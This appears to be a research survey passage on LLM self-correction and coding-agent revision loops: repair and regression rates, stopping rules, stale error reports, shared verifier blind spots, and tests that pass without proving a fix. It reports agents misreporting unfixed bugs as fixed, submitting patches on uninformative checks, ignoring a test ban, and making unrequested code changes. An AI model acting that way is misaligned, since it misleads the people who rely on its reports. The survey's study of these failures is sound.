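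Liu and Meng (April 2026) state in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* that a model should iterate only when ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc). Here the error correction rate (ECR) is $\alpha$, the error introduction rate (EIR) is $\beta$, and accuracy (Acc) is $q$. Multiplying out gives $\alpha(1-q) > \beta q$, which is the condition $\Delta q > 0$ again. Reitich (2026) derives the same boundary in *Correction and Corruption* and points out that the required ratio rises steeply with accuracy. The repair rate must be more than 3 times the regression rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. So at 95%, even a model that repairs every error loses accuracy if it breaks more than about 5% of right answers.

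Repair rates vary a lot between models, even with good feedback. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, a checker gives the model detailed feedback on each constraint it has violated. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. If 90% of results were already right, revision at Opus 4.6's repair rate would lower overall accuracy if it broke more than about 7% of the right results. At o3's repair rate, the limit would be only about 2%.

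### What happens over many rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what follows if both rates stay constant. In the notation used here, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$q_t = q^* + (1-\alpha-\beta)^t\,(q_0 - q^*)$$

Repeated revision therefore moves accuracy toward the break-even point, whatever the starting accuracy. With the rates from the example, three rounds raise one model's accuracy from 70% to 85.3% and lower another's from 95% to 86.0%. A perfect verifier protects every right answer, so $\beta$ is zero and accuracy moves toward 100%. The formula fitted well when Yang and colleagues tested it against five rounds of revision on eight models and eight datasets, but they only asked the models the same question again, without outside feedback.

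Constant rates are less plausible when a harness retries only failed tasks. The easy failures get repaired first, so the remaining ones are harder and $\alpha$ falls. Dixit (2026), in *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*, tested an agent that edits and analyses photographs with vision tools. It completed 62% of tasks after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. The first retry therefore repaired 21% of the unsolved tasks, the next 17%, and the last two about 8% each. These percentages are unreliable because another copy of the model judged success, and because Dixit also reports that only 25% to 33% of first failures were ever corrected, whereas the completion figures imply 45%.

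Stronger models show the same flattening on programming tasks. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four programming benchmarks and found that 53% of the total improvement came at the first retry. Of the runs that never recovered, 38% produced the same wrong program ten times in a row, and 49% did so when the prompt included the full history of attempts. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one other first attempt at the task had passed. These results suggest that there is little reason for the harness to run more revisions of the same kind if the program comes back unchanged or if several fresh attempts all fail.

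Strong models may also have a lower $\alpha$. In Li's small experiment, GPT-3.5 had repaired 68% of its errors by the third round, while DeepSeek repaired 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. If that pattern holds, a high $q$ and a low $\alpha$ tend to occur together, and both are reasons not to revise.

Repeated revision helps most when many first attempts fail and the feedback is precise. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translate reasoning problems into logic programs and correct the programs using feedback from a solver. Revision raised the average score from 54.6% to 78.0%. DeepSeek V3 used more than five revisions per problem, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged fewer than one.

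### Measured repair and regression rates

Average scores before and after revision don't show how often revision breaks correct answers or how often it repairs wrong ones. In the GPT-4 experiment by Huang and colleagues, accuracy on 200 problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision. Reitich shows that this drop is consistent with anything from 8 broken answers and no repairs to 17 broken answers and 9 repairs. Finding the actual numbers requires a record of each answer before and after revision.

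Reitich kept such records for 500 arithmetic problems. One model solved each problem alone, then solved it again after being shown another model's worked solution. The break-even column below is calculated from the counts.

| Model solving the problem | Right before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Break-even | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, with Mistral's solution | 83.8% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 59% | 67.4% |
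| Mistral, with Llama 3.2's solution | 34.6% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 93% | 85.2% |

Llama started far above its break-even point and Mistral far below. A harness designer who had tried only the Mistral arrangement could easily conclude that a second opinion always helps.

Extra context can also lead a model to break more working code. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, but broke 100 when the prompt also contained helper material written by Mistral. The same material might help repair failing programs, which the experiment left out.

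Rates measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another. Reitich's pooled rates predicted accuracy to within about 0.8 points on new problems with the same mix of difficulty, but were off by 7 points on average when all the problems had the same difficulty.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the largest collection of measurements, covering 29 open models and three tasks: answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, solving school mathematics problems, and judging whether a causal claim follows from correlations. The models revised without new evidence, and accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points in mathematics even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, because only 17.4% of its answers were right at the start. That starting accuracy is suspiciously low for this model, and much of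 the gain may come from fixing answers that were cut short or badly formatted. If the model had started at 80% and had broken right answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates, it would have lost about eight points.

Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide whether to revise a first answer, based on its confidence and format. On the passage questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% when it kept every first answer, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% with the classifier. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal task, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier prevented the entire gain. Zhang could not confirm that every classifier was tested on data it had not been tuned on, so the classifiers' successes are less certain than the counts of repaired and broken answers.

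Liu and Meng measured the effect of revision on seven models, including proprietary ones. Revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged for o4-mini, and lowered it for the other four, including GPT-5. A regression rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not. This can't be a general threshold, since the formula allows a much higher rate when $q$ is low or $\alpha$ is high. Their more useful result is that telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first cut its regression rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Most of the improvement from SCoRe's training likewise came from leaving right answers alone.

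All these figures give repairs and breakages equal weight. If breaking a working result does $\lambda$ times as much harm as a repair does good, the break-even point moves to $\alpha/(\alpha+\lambda\beta)$. With the example rates and $\lambda = 5$, it drops from 0.86 to 0.55. Zhang includes this weight and a penalty for computing time in the theory, but reports no experiments with either.

### Finding a correct program and losing it

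Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, studied what happens when a harness keeps asking for revisions regardless. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, revise 30 short, buggy Python functions three times each. They did this for every combination of five random seeds and six kinds of feedback, for a total of 900 runs. A program counted as correct only if it passed three sets of tests: visible tests, whose results the model could see; challenge tests, which a harness could use as a gate; and hidden tests.

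In 150 of those runs, the model received an up-to-date error report that listed the failing inputs. After one revision, 82.0% of the programs were correct, compared with 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. Over the same revisions, the share of runs that had produced a correct program at some point rose from 82.0% to 84.7% and then 85.3%. A study that counts a run as solved if any attempt succeeds would therefore report steady progress.

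These percentages imply that the second revision repaired 4 of 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of 123 correct ones, so $\alpha$ was about 0.15, $\beta$ about 0.21 and the break-even point about 41%. Accuracy was already 82%, twice the break-even point, so the loop should have stopped before this revision.

Correctness didn't fall with less detailed feedback. When the model learned only whether the program had passed, correctness stayed at 70.0% and then rose to 72.0%. With no report, it stayed at 68.7% and then rose to 70.7%. The detailed report produced the best first revision but by far the worst second one, so this experiment doesn't support a general rule that more rounds do harm.

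### Old error reports bring back old bugs

Kinds of feedback are hard to compare within free-running loops, because the feedback affects which programs become correct and could then be broken by a later revision. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues froze one wrong and one correct version of each of 27 functions and asked for a single revision of each, varying the feedback but not the starting code. The prompt allowed the model to return the program unchanged. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version. Each figure below is out of 135 revisions.

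| What the model received | Wrong programs repaired (7B) | Wrong programs repaired (14B) | Correct programs broken (7B) | Correct programs broken (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 105 | 115 | 0 | 4 |
| Current error report | 113 | 120 | 5 | 4 |
| No report | 97 | 126 | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of matching length | 105 | 119 | 2 | 17 |
| Outdated error report | not tested | not tested | 12 | 34 |

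The outdated report accurately described the incorrect version of the program but was presented as if it described the correct one. It led the larger model to break 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 when the report was current. The difference is 22.2 percentage points (95% interval 8.9 to 37.0).

One function should encrypt text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet, but the buggy version moved letters 12 places. When the smaller model was given the fixed version and the old report, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were accurate, but the failures it listed no longer occurred.

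Outdated content does not explain all of this effect. Neutral text of the same length led the larger model to break 17 programs, which suggests that any long report encourages editing. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the outdated report and the neutral text after correcting for multiple comparisons. Of their twelve planned comparisons across the two models, only the one between outdated and current reports on the larger model was significant after the correction. The larger model also repaired most programs without a report.

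### Stopping rules compared

Gao and colleagues also replayed the 900 runs with different stopping rules, applying each rule to the same programs. Each rule accepts the first revision that meets its condition and rejects the run if none of the three revisions does.

| The loop stops when | Runs accepted | Accepted programs that were wrong | Runs accepted with a correct program | Average revisions |
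|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares itself finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% | 1.03 |
| It declares itself finished and visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% | 1.55 |
| A 14B model approves | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% | 1.52 |
| Challenge tests pass | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% | 1.52 |
| A 14B model approves, challenge tests pass and the feedback was current | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 2.27 |

The model's own declaration is nearly useless as a stopping rule because the model accepts almost everything immediately. Adding the visible tests removed most false acceptances and also raised the number of correct results, since rejected programs were revised again. Such a gate also improves the harness's estimate of $q$. Among accepted programs $q$ was 97.6%, so a model with $\alpha = 0.6$ would need a regression rate below 1.5% for another revision to be worthwhile.

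The zero error rate for challenge tests is optimistic because the challenge and hidden tests came from the same collection, so the gate closely resembled the final grading. With only 30 functions, the true error rate could be as high as 9.5%. The poor result in the last row is also partly due to the experiment's design, because in half of the runs the model had received outdated feedback or none, so those runs could not meet the condition.

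Gao and colleagues ran another 540 trials with the 7B model to test how it would behave if the harness enforced a rule while the model worked, which a replay cannot show. In half of them, the harness accepted every readable patch. In the other half, it checked that feedback matched the current program, accepted a patch only if it passed the challenge tests, and otherwise kept the last good version.

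The unguarded loop broke 13 of 135 correct starting programs, and the guarded loop broke none. The unguarded loop repaired 100 of 135 wrong starting programs, and the guarded loop repaired 93. The guarded loop thus ended with slightly more correct programs, 228 against 222, but it accepted fewer correct programs as finished, 211 against 219. Gao and colleagues had decided in advance that the guard must not lower this second measure by more than five percentage points. The estimated reduction was 3.0 points, but the interval extended to 8.5, so the guard failed the test. The guard's benefit is also uncertain, because all 13 breakages came from three functions.

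They then tried a similar set of guards on 24 historical bugs from nine Python projects, using four models, the largest with at least 32 billion parameters. The results are inconclusive because the agents rarely finished. Most runs used up their budget of actions, and the harness accepted only 4 to 12 results from the 288 runs per model. With one model, six of the nine results that the guarded harness accepted were wrong. No guard had a statistically significant effect. The controlled experiments on single functions used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they do not establish how often a frontier model would break a working program.

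### When two verifiers share a blind spot

A common way to reduce false acceptance is to require two verifiers to agree. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the probabilities that each one passes a wrong program. The probability that both pass it is

$$f_1 f_2 + D$$

where $D$ measures how much more often they make the same mistake than they would by chance.

Suppose each verifier passes 10 of 100 wrong programs. If their errors are independent, requiring both to pass a program lets through about one of the 100, or 1%. But if neither checks for an empty list, seven of the ten programs each one passes may be the same. Then $D$ is 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06, and 7% of wrong programs get through. The second verifier catches three of the first one's ten mistakes, compared with the nine expected if their errors were independent.

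Gao and colleagues measured almost exactly this for the 7B and 14B Qwen models, when each accepted the 70% of programs it rated highest. $D$ was 0.060, with a wide interval from 0.001 to 0.133. By a rough calculation from their figures, each model passed about a tenth of the wrong programs.

Choosing a second verifier from another developer is not enough by itself. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the 14B Qwen model, but DeepSeek was a much worse verifier and passed roughly half of the wrong programs. Together, the two would have let through about 5% to 6% of the wrong programs, only slightly better than the 7% for the two Qwen models. A second verifier needs to be accurate as well as make different errors from the first, and each added verifier also rejects some correct work.

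### Rules for a revision loop

Gao and colleagues turn their findings into a contract between the model and the harness, which begins with the evidence. Every test report carries a label:

$$E = (h_{\text{code}},\ h_{\text{suite}},\ \text{execution id},\ \text{payload})$$

The two $h$ terms are hashes, short fingerprints of the program and the test suite, and the payload is the report. If the program hash in the report differs from the current program's, the harness may not use the report for a revision and reruns the tests. In a replay of the recorded runs, this check caught every breakage that followed an outdated report, 12 for the smaller model and 34 for the larger.

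Fingerprints do not help when a document is out of date with the code it describes, because the outdated document is part of the current version. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents on projects whose instruction files contradicted the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code. A one-sentence instruction that made the agents follow the code stopped the rewriting altogether. The problem is harder for robots, because a harness can record when a camera took a picture but cannot use a fingerprint to check whether an object has moved since.

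The contract also requires the harness to save the last version that passed its checks. The harness can then try one more revision and, if that fails, stop and submit the saved version. In the replay, a checkpoint that used the challenge tests blocked all 19 breakages by the smaller model and 67 of 69 by the larger one, more than the fingerprints did.

Returning to an earlier version is often better than repairing a damaged one. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), models followed a series of incorrect instructions that damaged their code, then had five passes to repair it. Most of the damaged programs never recovered, and progress levelled off after two passes, even for reasoning models. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts with 42 programs that acted without authorization. How often a model restored safety depended on whether it edited the failing program or the original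 version, even when the failure reports were the same. Falling back to the original also gave protection during the repair.

A checkpoint preserves only the properties its tests cover. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) describes how code can become less secure over successive revisions when the only checks are whether it compiles and passes functional tests. Each new checkpoint would then save the less secure version as verified.

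The harness can also be too strict about which drafts the model may build on. *DynaFix* (2025) follows GPT-4 and GPT-4o as they repair programs over several steps. In more than half of the successful repairs that needed refinement, at least one step did not reduce the number of failing tests, and in 6% to 8% the number rose temporarily. A harness that discarded every draft without immediate improvement would have prevented these repairs. Some of the seven repairs missing from Gao's guarded loop may have been of this kind. A sensible harness would let the model continue from an imperfect working copy, keep the checkpoint unchanged, and submit only a version that passes.

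The contract also requires the model to choose one of three actions: keep the program unchanged, patch it, or escalate to someone else. Without an explicit option to keep the program, a harness can count a reply with no edit as a broken patch. This happened with all five programs that the smaller model was recorded as breaking when it had a current error report. The model replied only that it was done, and the harness treated the missing code as a failed program.

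Models also need encouragement to use the option of changing nothing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports about problems that had already been fixed. The five models, in four harnesses, made unwanted changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first reduced these changes, but the agents then also left partly fixed bugs alone. A stronger bias towards keeping the old answer can make a second pass a waste of computing time. In one of Zhang's mathematics runs, a model had to answer either KEEP or CHANGE, and unclear replies counted as KEEP. The model had 533 right answers both before and after revision, and it neither corrected a wrong answer nor changed a right one to a wrong one.

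Finally, the harness should have a fixed stopping criterion before the loop begins. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) stops when the estimated remaining error changes by less than 0.05, when the answer flips back to an earlier one, or after three rounds. If the estimated error rises by more than 0.1, the harness returns to the previous version. On 440 reasoning tasks with GPT-4, accuracy was 79.8% with both the stopping rules and the return to earlier versions, 77.1% without the return, and 76.7% without the stopping rules. However, the error estimate comes from the model's own agreement, confidence and logic checks, so the loop also stops when the model rates a wrong answer the same way twice. A stable estimate is therefore a reason to stop revising, but it doesn't justify accepting the answer.

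Passing tests are a better criterion, though they can end the work too early. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines coding agents on whole repositories and asks what would have happened if the harness had stopped them once the tests had passed, or had passed twice. The effect on the share of problems solved is

$$\Delta Q = -\,r\,u\,\delta$$

where $r$ is the share of runs in which the rule applies, $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch afterwards, and $\delta$ is the number of repairs minus breakages per change. In other words, $\delta$ is the quantity $(1-q)\alpha - q\beta$, counted over the changes agents make after their tests pass.

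For SWE-agent, a widely used harness, $\delta$ was 0.08 under the stricter rule, so its later changes still did slightly more good than harm. It made such changes in 40% of runs, and stopping at the first pass would have lowered its score by 2.8 points. mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness, had almost the same $\delta$ but made later changes in only 10% of runs, and stopping would have lowered its score by 0.3 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $\delta$ was negative, meaning that later changes broke more patches than they repaired, and stopping at the first pass would have raised the score by 1.7 points. A team can find out which case applies by logging whether each patch was correct before and after every later change.

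For Qwen3-Coder, Gemma-4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, the rules applied in at most 6% of runs, because the repository's tests seldom passed in these models' runs. A loop that runs until it succeeds therefore also needs a budget limit and a fallback for when it reaches that limit, such as passing the problem to a person along with the last verified version.

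## Repairing programs and testing the repair

A coding agent usually stops when its tests pass, and it has often chosen or written those tests itself. How reliably a pass indicates a correct repair depends on how the agent made the repair.

A repair starts with a bug report and a copy of the repository. The agent typically writes a short script that triggers the bug, runs it, reads the error, finds the code responsible, edits it and runs the script again. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, give an example from Tornado, a Python networking library. A test failed with the message "current IOLoop already exists" and the line number where the error was raised. GPT-5.4 mini declared the task done without changing any files. When asked afterwards what had gone wrong, it suggested, based on the error output, that a condition in the setup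 function was reversed. Five further attempts all fixed the bug, including one given no information about the failure.

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts how often agents ran tests in 7,745 published logs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Each task gives the agent an issue and the repository from before the fix. When the agent submits a patch, the benchmark applies it to a clean copy and runs the developers' tests, which were withheld from the agent. Agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, ranging from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in one harness to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in another. In every configuration, tests passed more often late in a run than early, which is consistent with the patches improving.

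### What feedback adds to another attempt

Self-Debugging (Xinyun Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early form of this loop. The harness runs the model's program and returns the output, which the model uses to revise the program. When Olausson and colleagues (2024) accounted for the extra model calls, self-repair helped less than earlier reports had suggested, and drawing more independent samples could work better.

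Starting over is also a strong baseline for repairs in whole repositories. Ye and colleagues collected 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix real Python bugs, and a retry with the original prompt fixed 29.8% of them. Retries that also included a record of the failure did 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points better, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

A failure report usually combines the failing program, evidence of what it got wrong, and an instruction to try again. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated these parts and added a placebo. İşcan used small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and selected 290 pairs of a model and a short Python task in which all eight earlier attempts had failed. Each pair got four new attempts under each condition, and counted as solved if any attempt passed both the visible tests and a hidden set. The totals in the second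 and fourth rows below are calculated from the differences İşcan reports.

| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failing program | 8 |
| Its failing program and up to six failed test cases | 26 |
| Its failing program and the same number of generic tips | 11 |

The model did worse when it saw the failing program, much as wrong drafts hurt performance in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Adding the failed test cases reversed this, while the generic tips mostly did not, so the content of the feedback seems to matter. But even with the test cases, the model only did as well as it would have with no feedback at all, and the prompt was more than three times as long.

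The tie does not prove that the two approaches are equally good, and İşcan does not claim this. If anything, the choice of tasks should have put fresh attempts at a disadvantage, since eight fresh attempts had already failed on every task. The benefit over the placebo is less secure than its p-value of 0.004 suggests, because the placebo did better in a separate sample of 60.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, cites the study for the idea that feedback helps by proving a program wrong, but omits that fresh attempts worked equally well. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) extends the placebo method to small training runs. One of its controls pairs a task with an error from another task.

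Results from models this small are weak evidence about commercial agents, which Lin and colleagues tested directly. They kept each harness fixed and varied only its access to test runs. In the strictest setting, the prompt forbade running the project's tests, and the project's dependencies were missing. The table shows how many of 100 tasks were solved in each case. Lite and Verified are two subsets of SWE-bench tasks.

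| Agent | Tasks | Tests forbidden | Tests unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13 | 14 |

The average gap for the two commercial agents was 1.25 points. Without tests, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long, while Codex saved much less.

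Lin and colleagues found no significant difference, but their data are consistent with a real benefit of a few points from testing. When they checked whether the results were equivalent to within five points, only one of the six comparisons passed. Claude Code also sometimes ran tests despite the ban. When the researchers blocked its test commands outright, it solved 63 of the Verified tasks, compared with 67 when it could test freely.

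The agents may also have remembered some of the published fixes, which would make tests less necessary. Lin and colleagues point out that Qwen's training data predates SWE-bench Verified, but this is weak evidence against memorization because Verified is a selection from an older benchmark whose fixes were already public. Their better argument is that the two settings rarely produced identical patches.

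Lin and colleagues also found that OpenCode did best when the prompt gave it a budget of one test run, solving 14 and 17 tasks. They suggest that unlimited test output had crowded its context. But the agent still launched 11 to 13 test runs per task with that budget, about as many as with no limit, so the explanation doesn't fit. The finding is therefore probably not a reason to limit testing.

Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed runs had passed the agent's own checks, so testing gave the agent no error to correct.

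### What a passing test proves

Xu and Wu (2026) give the example of an agent that edits a date formatter to fix how it handles some locales, then writes a test that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would have passed before the edit too. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* measured how often agents rely on such tests.

The standard safeguard is the fail-to-pass criterion, which Mündler and colleagues defined in 2024 for SWT-Bench, a benchmark of test writing. A test meets the criterion if it fails on the original code and passes on the developers' fix. The failure shows the test can detect something wrong with the old code, and the pass shows it accepts at least one correct repair.

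Xu and Wu recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit, in 643 runs on 110 tasks. They then replayed each check on the buggy code, the agent's version and the developers' fix, which the agent did not have. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no information about whether the bug was fixed. In 23.8% of runs without added feedback, the agent submitted a patch based only on such checks. These checks can still catch regressions in the behavior they cover.

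In another group of runs, the harness flagged any passing test that would also have passed on the buggy code. Compared with a general reminder to reconsider its evidence, this reduced the share of runs that ended on uninformative checks by 7.8 points, but it did not detectably change how many bugs the agent fixed. With a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder alone had a similar effect, and flagging these tests added nothing measurable. Better evidence is presumably more useful to whoever decides whether to accept the patch than to the agent writing it.

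A test can meet the fail-to-pass criterion and still misjudge other patches. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, collected 82,579 patches that agents had written for 619 tasks and labelled each one correct or wrong according to the official tests. They then ran test suites written by 12 agent configurations on these patches. Four of the results are:

| Model that wrote the tests | Met fail-to-pass | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
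|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is the benchmark's main score. It is very strict, because an average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones, and misjudging even one fails the task. The previous two columns are more useful to a harness designer, because they show how much a test result should change the estimated probability that a patch is correct.

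Let $q$ again be the probability that a patch is correct before testing. If the tests accept a share $a$ of correct patches and a share $f$ of wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{q\,a}{q\,a + (1-q)\,f}$$

For GPT-5.6 Sol, $a$ is 0.50 and $f$ is about 0.11, if every undecided run counts as a wrong verdict. When 60% of patches are correct before testing, a patch that passes has an 87% chance of being correct. When only 20% are correct, that chance is 52%. In the 60% case, 46% of the patches that fail are also correct, so an agent that revises failing patches risks breaking working code.

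Some of these errors may be faults in the official tests. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its configuration listed several addresses under the `default_bind` setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's test met the fail-to-pass criterion but accepted an officially wrong patch because, unlike the official tests, it did not check the order of the addresses. It also rejected an officially correct patch because it required an error when the setting was empty. The bug report mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an error for an empty setting.

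In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers, programs that accept every valid solution to a task and reject all others. The models' verifiers rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The high rejection rates are partly due to verifiers that rejected every solution to a task. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, these verifiers produced at least 88% of each model's false rejections.

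The agents could have caught this, since they were able to test their verifiers before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that its mistaken rule already allowed. One verifier for a Django bug, for example, rejected legitimate edits to certain source files, but the agent tested it only with a fix in a permitted file, which passed. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing, and more tests of the same sort would not have exposed the rule. In the other eight cases, the agents submitted their verifiers even though no correct solution had ever passed. Yin and colleagues picked these 16 cases to explain known failures, so the even split can't be used to estimate how common either fault is.

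*ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces false rejections in a correction loop by checking the reference programs used to build the tests. A model writes several reference programs for the same problem, and the harness runs them all on about a thousand random inputs. A statistical model estimates each program's error rate from how their outputs agree, without an answer key, and the harness builds its tests from the most reliable program. With GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench, *ExeCRE* wrongly rejected correct programs 14.0 times on average, compared with 113.2 for an earlier self-correction method. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the reference programs share. It also needs problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, which many repository bugs lack.

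### A passing patch that leaves the bug in place

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Django sends the output of its command-line tools through a wrapper object. Programs often hold text in a buffer, and calling `flush()` should send it out immediately, but calling it on the wrapper did nothing.

The official test writes "Working...", calls `flush()`, writes "OK" and then checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point. Qwen3-Coder-30B added a flush to the wrapper's `write()` method and left `flush()` unchanged. The test passed because each write now triggered a flush. Gao traced the flushes and found that none came from the line that was supposed to trigger one. Another model, Devstral Small 2, repaired `flush()` itself.

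| Version | Official test | Calling `flush()` | Output that can only be written to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fails | Does nothing | Works |
| Official fix | Passes | Works | Works |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | Does nothing | Crashes |
| Devstral's patch | Passes | Works | Works |

The official test meets the fail-to-pass criterion, but both models' patches get the same result on it. No rule based only on the test's results on the old code, the patch and the official fix can distinguish the two patches. Gao distinguished them with a small change to the test, which clears the record of flushes after the write, then calls `flush()` alone and checks whether a new flush was recorded.

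The ineffective call might not matter much in daily use, since Qwen's version already sends text out after every write. The crash is more serious, because Django used to accept output objects that have a write method but no flush method, and the patch raises an exception on them.

The official test is even weaker than this suggests. Gao ran the official fix in a version of the test that bypassed the writes and never called `flush()`, and the check still passed. A flush had occurred anyway, apparently when Python disposed of the wrapper object. When Gao kept the object alive, the check failed as it should.

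This is one patch for one bug, so it is not evidence of how often agents make such mistakes. In Gao's study, several patches for another Django bug broke a function that the test runner uses at startup, so neither of the two selected tests began. In one of these runs, Devstral still reported the bug as fixed. A harness should record such a run as having no result, because it doesn't show whether the patch works.

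### Telling the agent to attack its own patch

A critical reader of Qwen's patch might have asked why `flush()` itself hadn't changed. One could therefore have the agent review its own work as an opponent would. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, using Qwen3-Coder-30B on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. After the agent submitted a patch, the researchers prompted it to assume that the patch was wrong and look for a concrete reason. It had to work out the right behaviour from the issue alone, not from its own code, and then test edge cases. The harness allowed up to three such reviews.

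| Procedure | Tasks solved, out of 500 | Agent steps per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 | 219 |
| Hostile self-review | 184 | 1,029 |
| Blind retry | 213 | 656 |
| Eight independent samples | 234 | 1,179 |
| Search with tests on old and patched code | 264 | 503 |
| The same search with tests on patched code only | 237 | 665 |

Hostile review solved five fewer tasks than a single attempt, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and used more than four times as many steps in total. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews changed no code. The agent could run tests during these reviews, so it had external feedback. But the same model chose what to test, so if it had misread an issue, its tests could repeat the misreading.

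The search in the last two rows tries up to eight combinations of code location and repair approach. For each patch, the harness runs the agent's own reproduction script with and without the patch. If the script passes both times, it never triggered the bug, so the patch scores zero and the harness abandons that location. If the script fails without the patch and passes with it, the patch scores at least 1.0 and the search can stop. The patch scores 1.2 if the repository's existing tests also pass and the script runs the changed lines.

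Most of the improvement over eight independent samples depends on running the old code. The search solved 27 fewer tasks without that run, but only three fewer without the checks on existing tests and changed lines, and eight fewer without the rule about abandoning locations. Any agent can check that a test fails on the old code, which is half of the fail-to-pass criterion, because it has the old code even when it lacks the official fix. This check would not have ruled out Qwen's flush patch, though, because a script modelled on Django's own test fails on the old code and passes on the patched code.

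These results come from one fairly small model, and a stronger one might review itself better. Mohsin and colleagues also scored the search on the same 500 tasks they used to develop their methods, so its lead may be somewhat smaller on other tasks.

They had more success training the model to write better tests. After fine-tuning it on successful repairs, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct patches and for tests that caught deliberately broken versions of a patch. The median test contained no assertions before reinforcement learning and 11 afterwards. On a fixed set of patches, training raised the share of wrong patches that the model's tests rejected from 70.0% to 87.4%, and the share of correct patches they accepted from 68.0% to 80.0%. When the original model still wrote the patches and the trained model only tested them, the share of tasks solved rose from 31.9%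 to 36.5%. The tests were weaker against mistakes unlike those in training, rejecting 74.0% of wrong patches written by other systems.

### From passing tests to changes worth merging

Benchmarks rely on tests too, so they share these weaknesses. Before building VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues audited the checkers of the benchmarks they drew on. They dropped all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, 35 of them because the checker counted skipped tests as passes. They also dropped three tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose checker misread test reports and could give full credit to a patch that did nothing.

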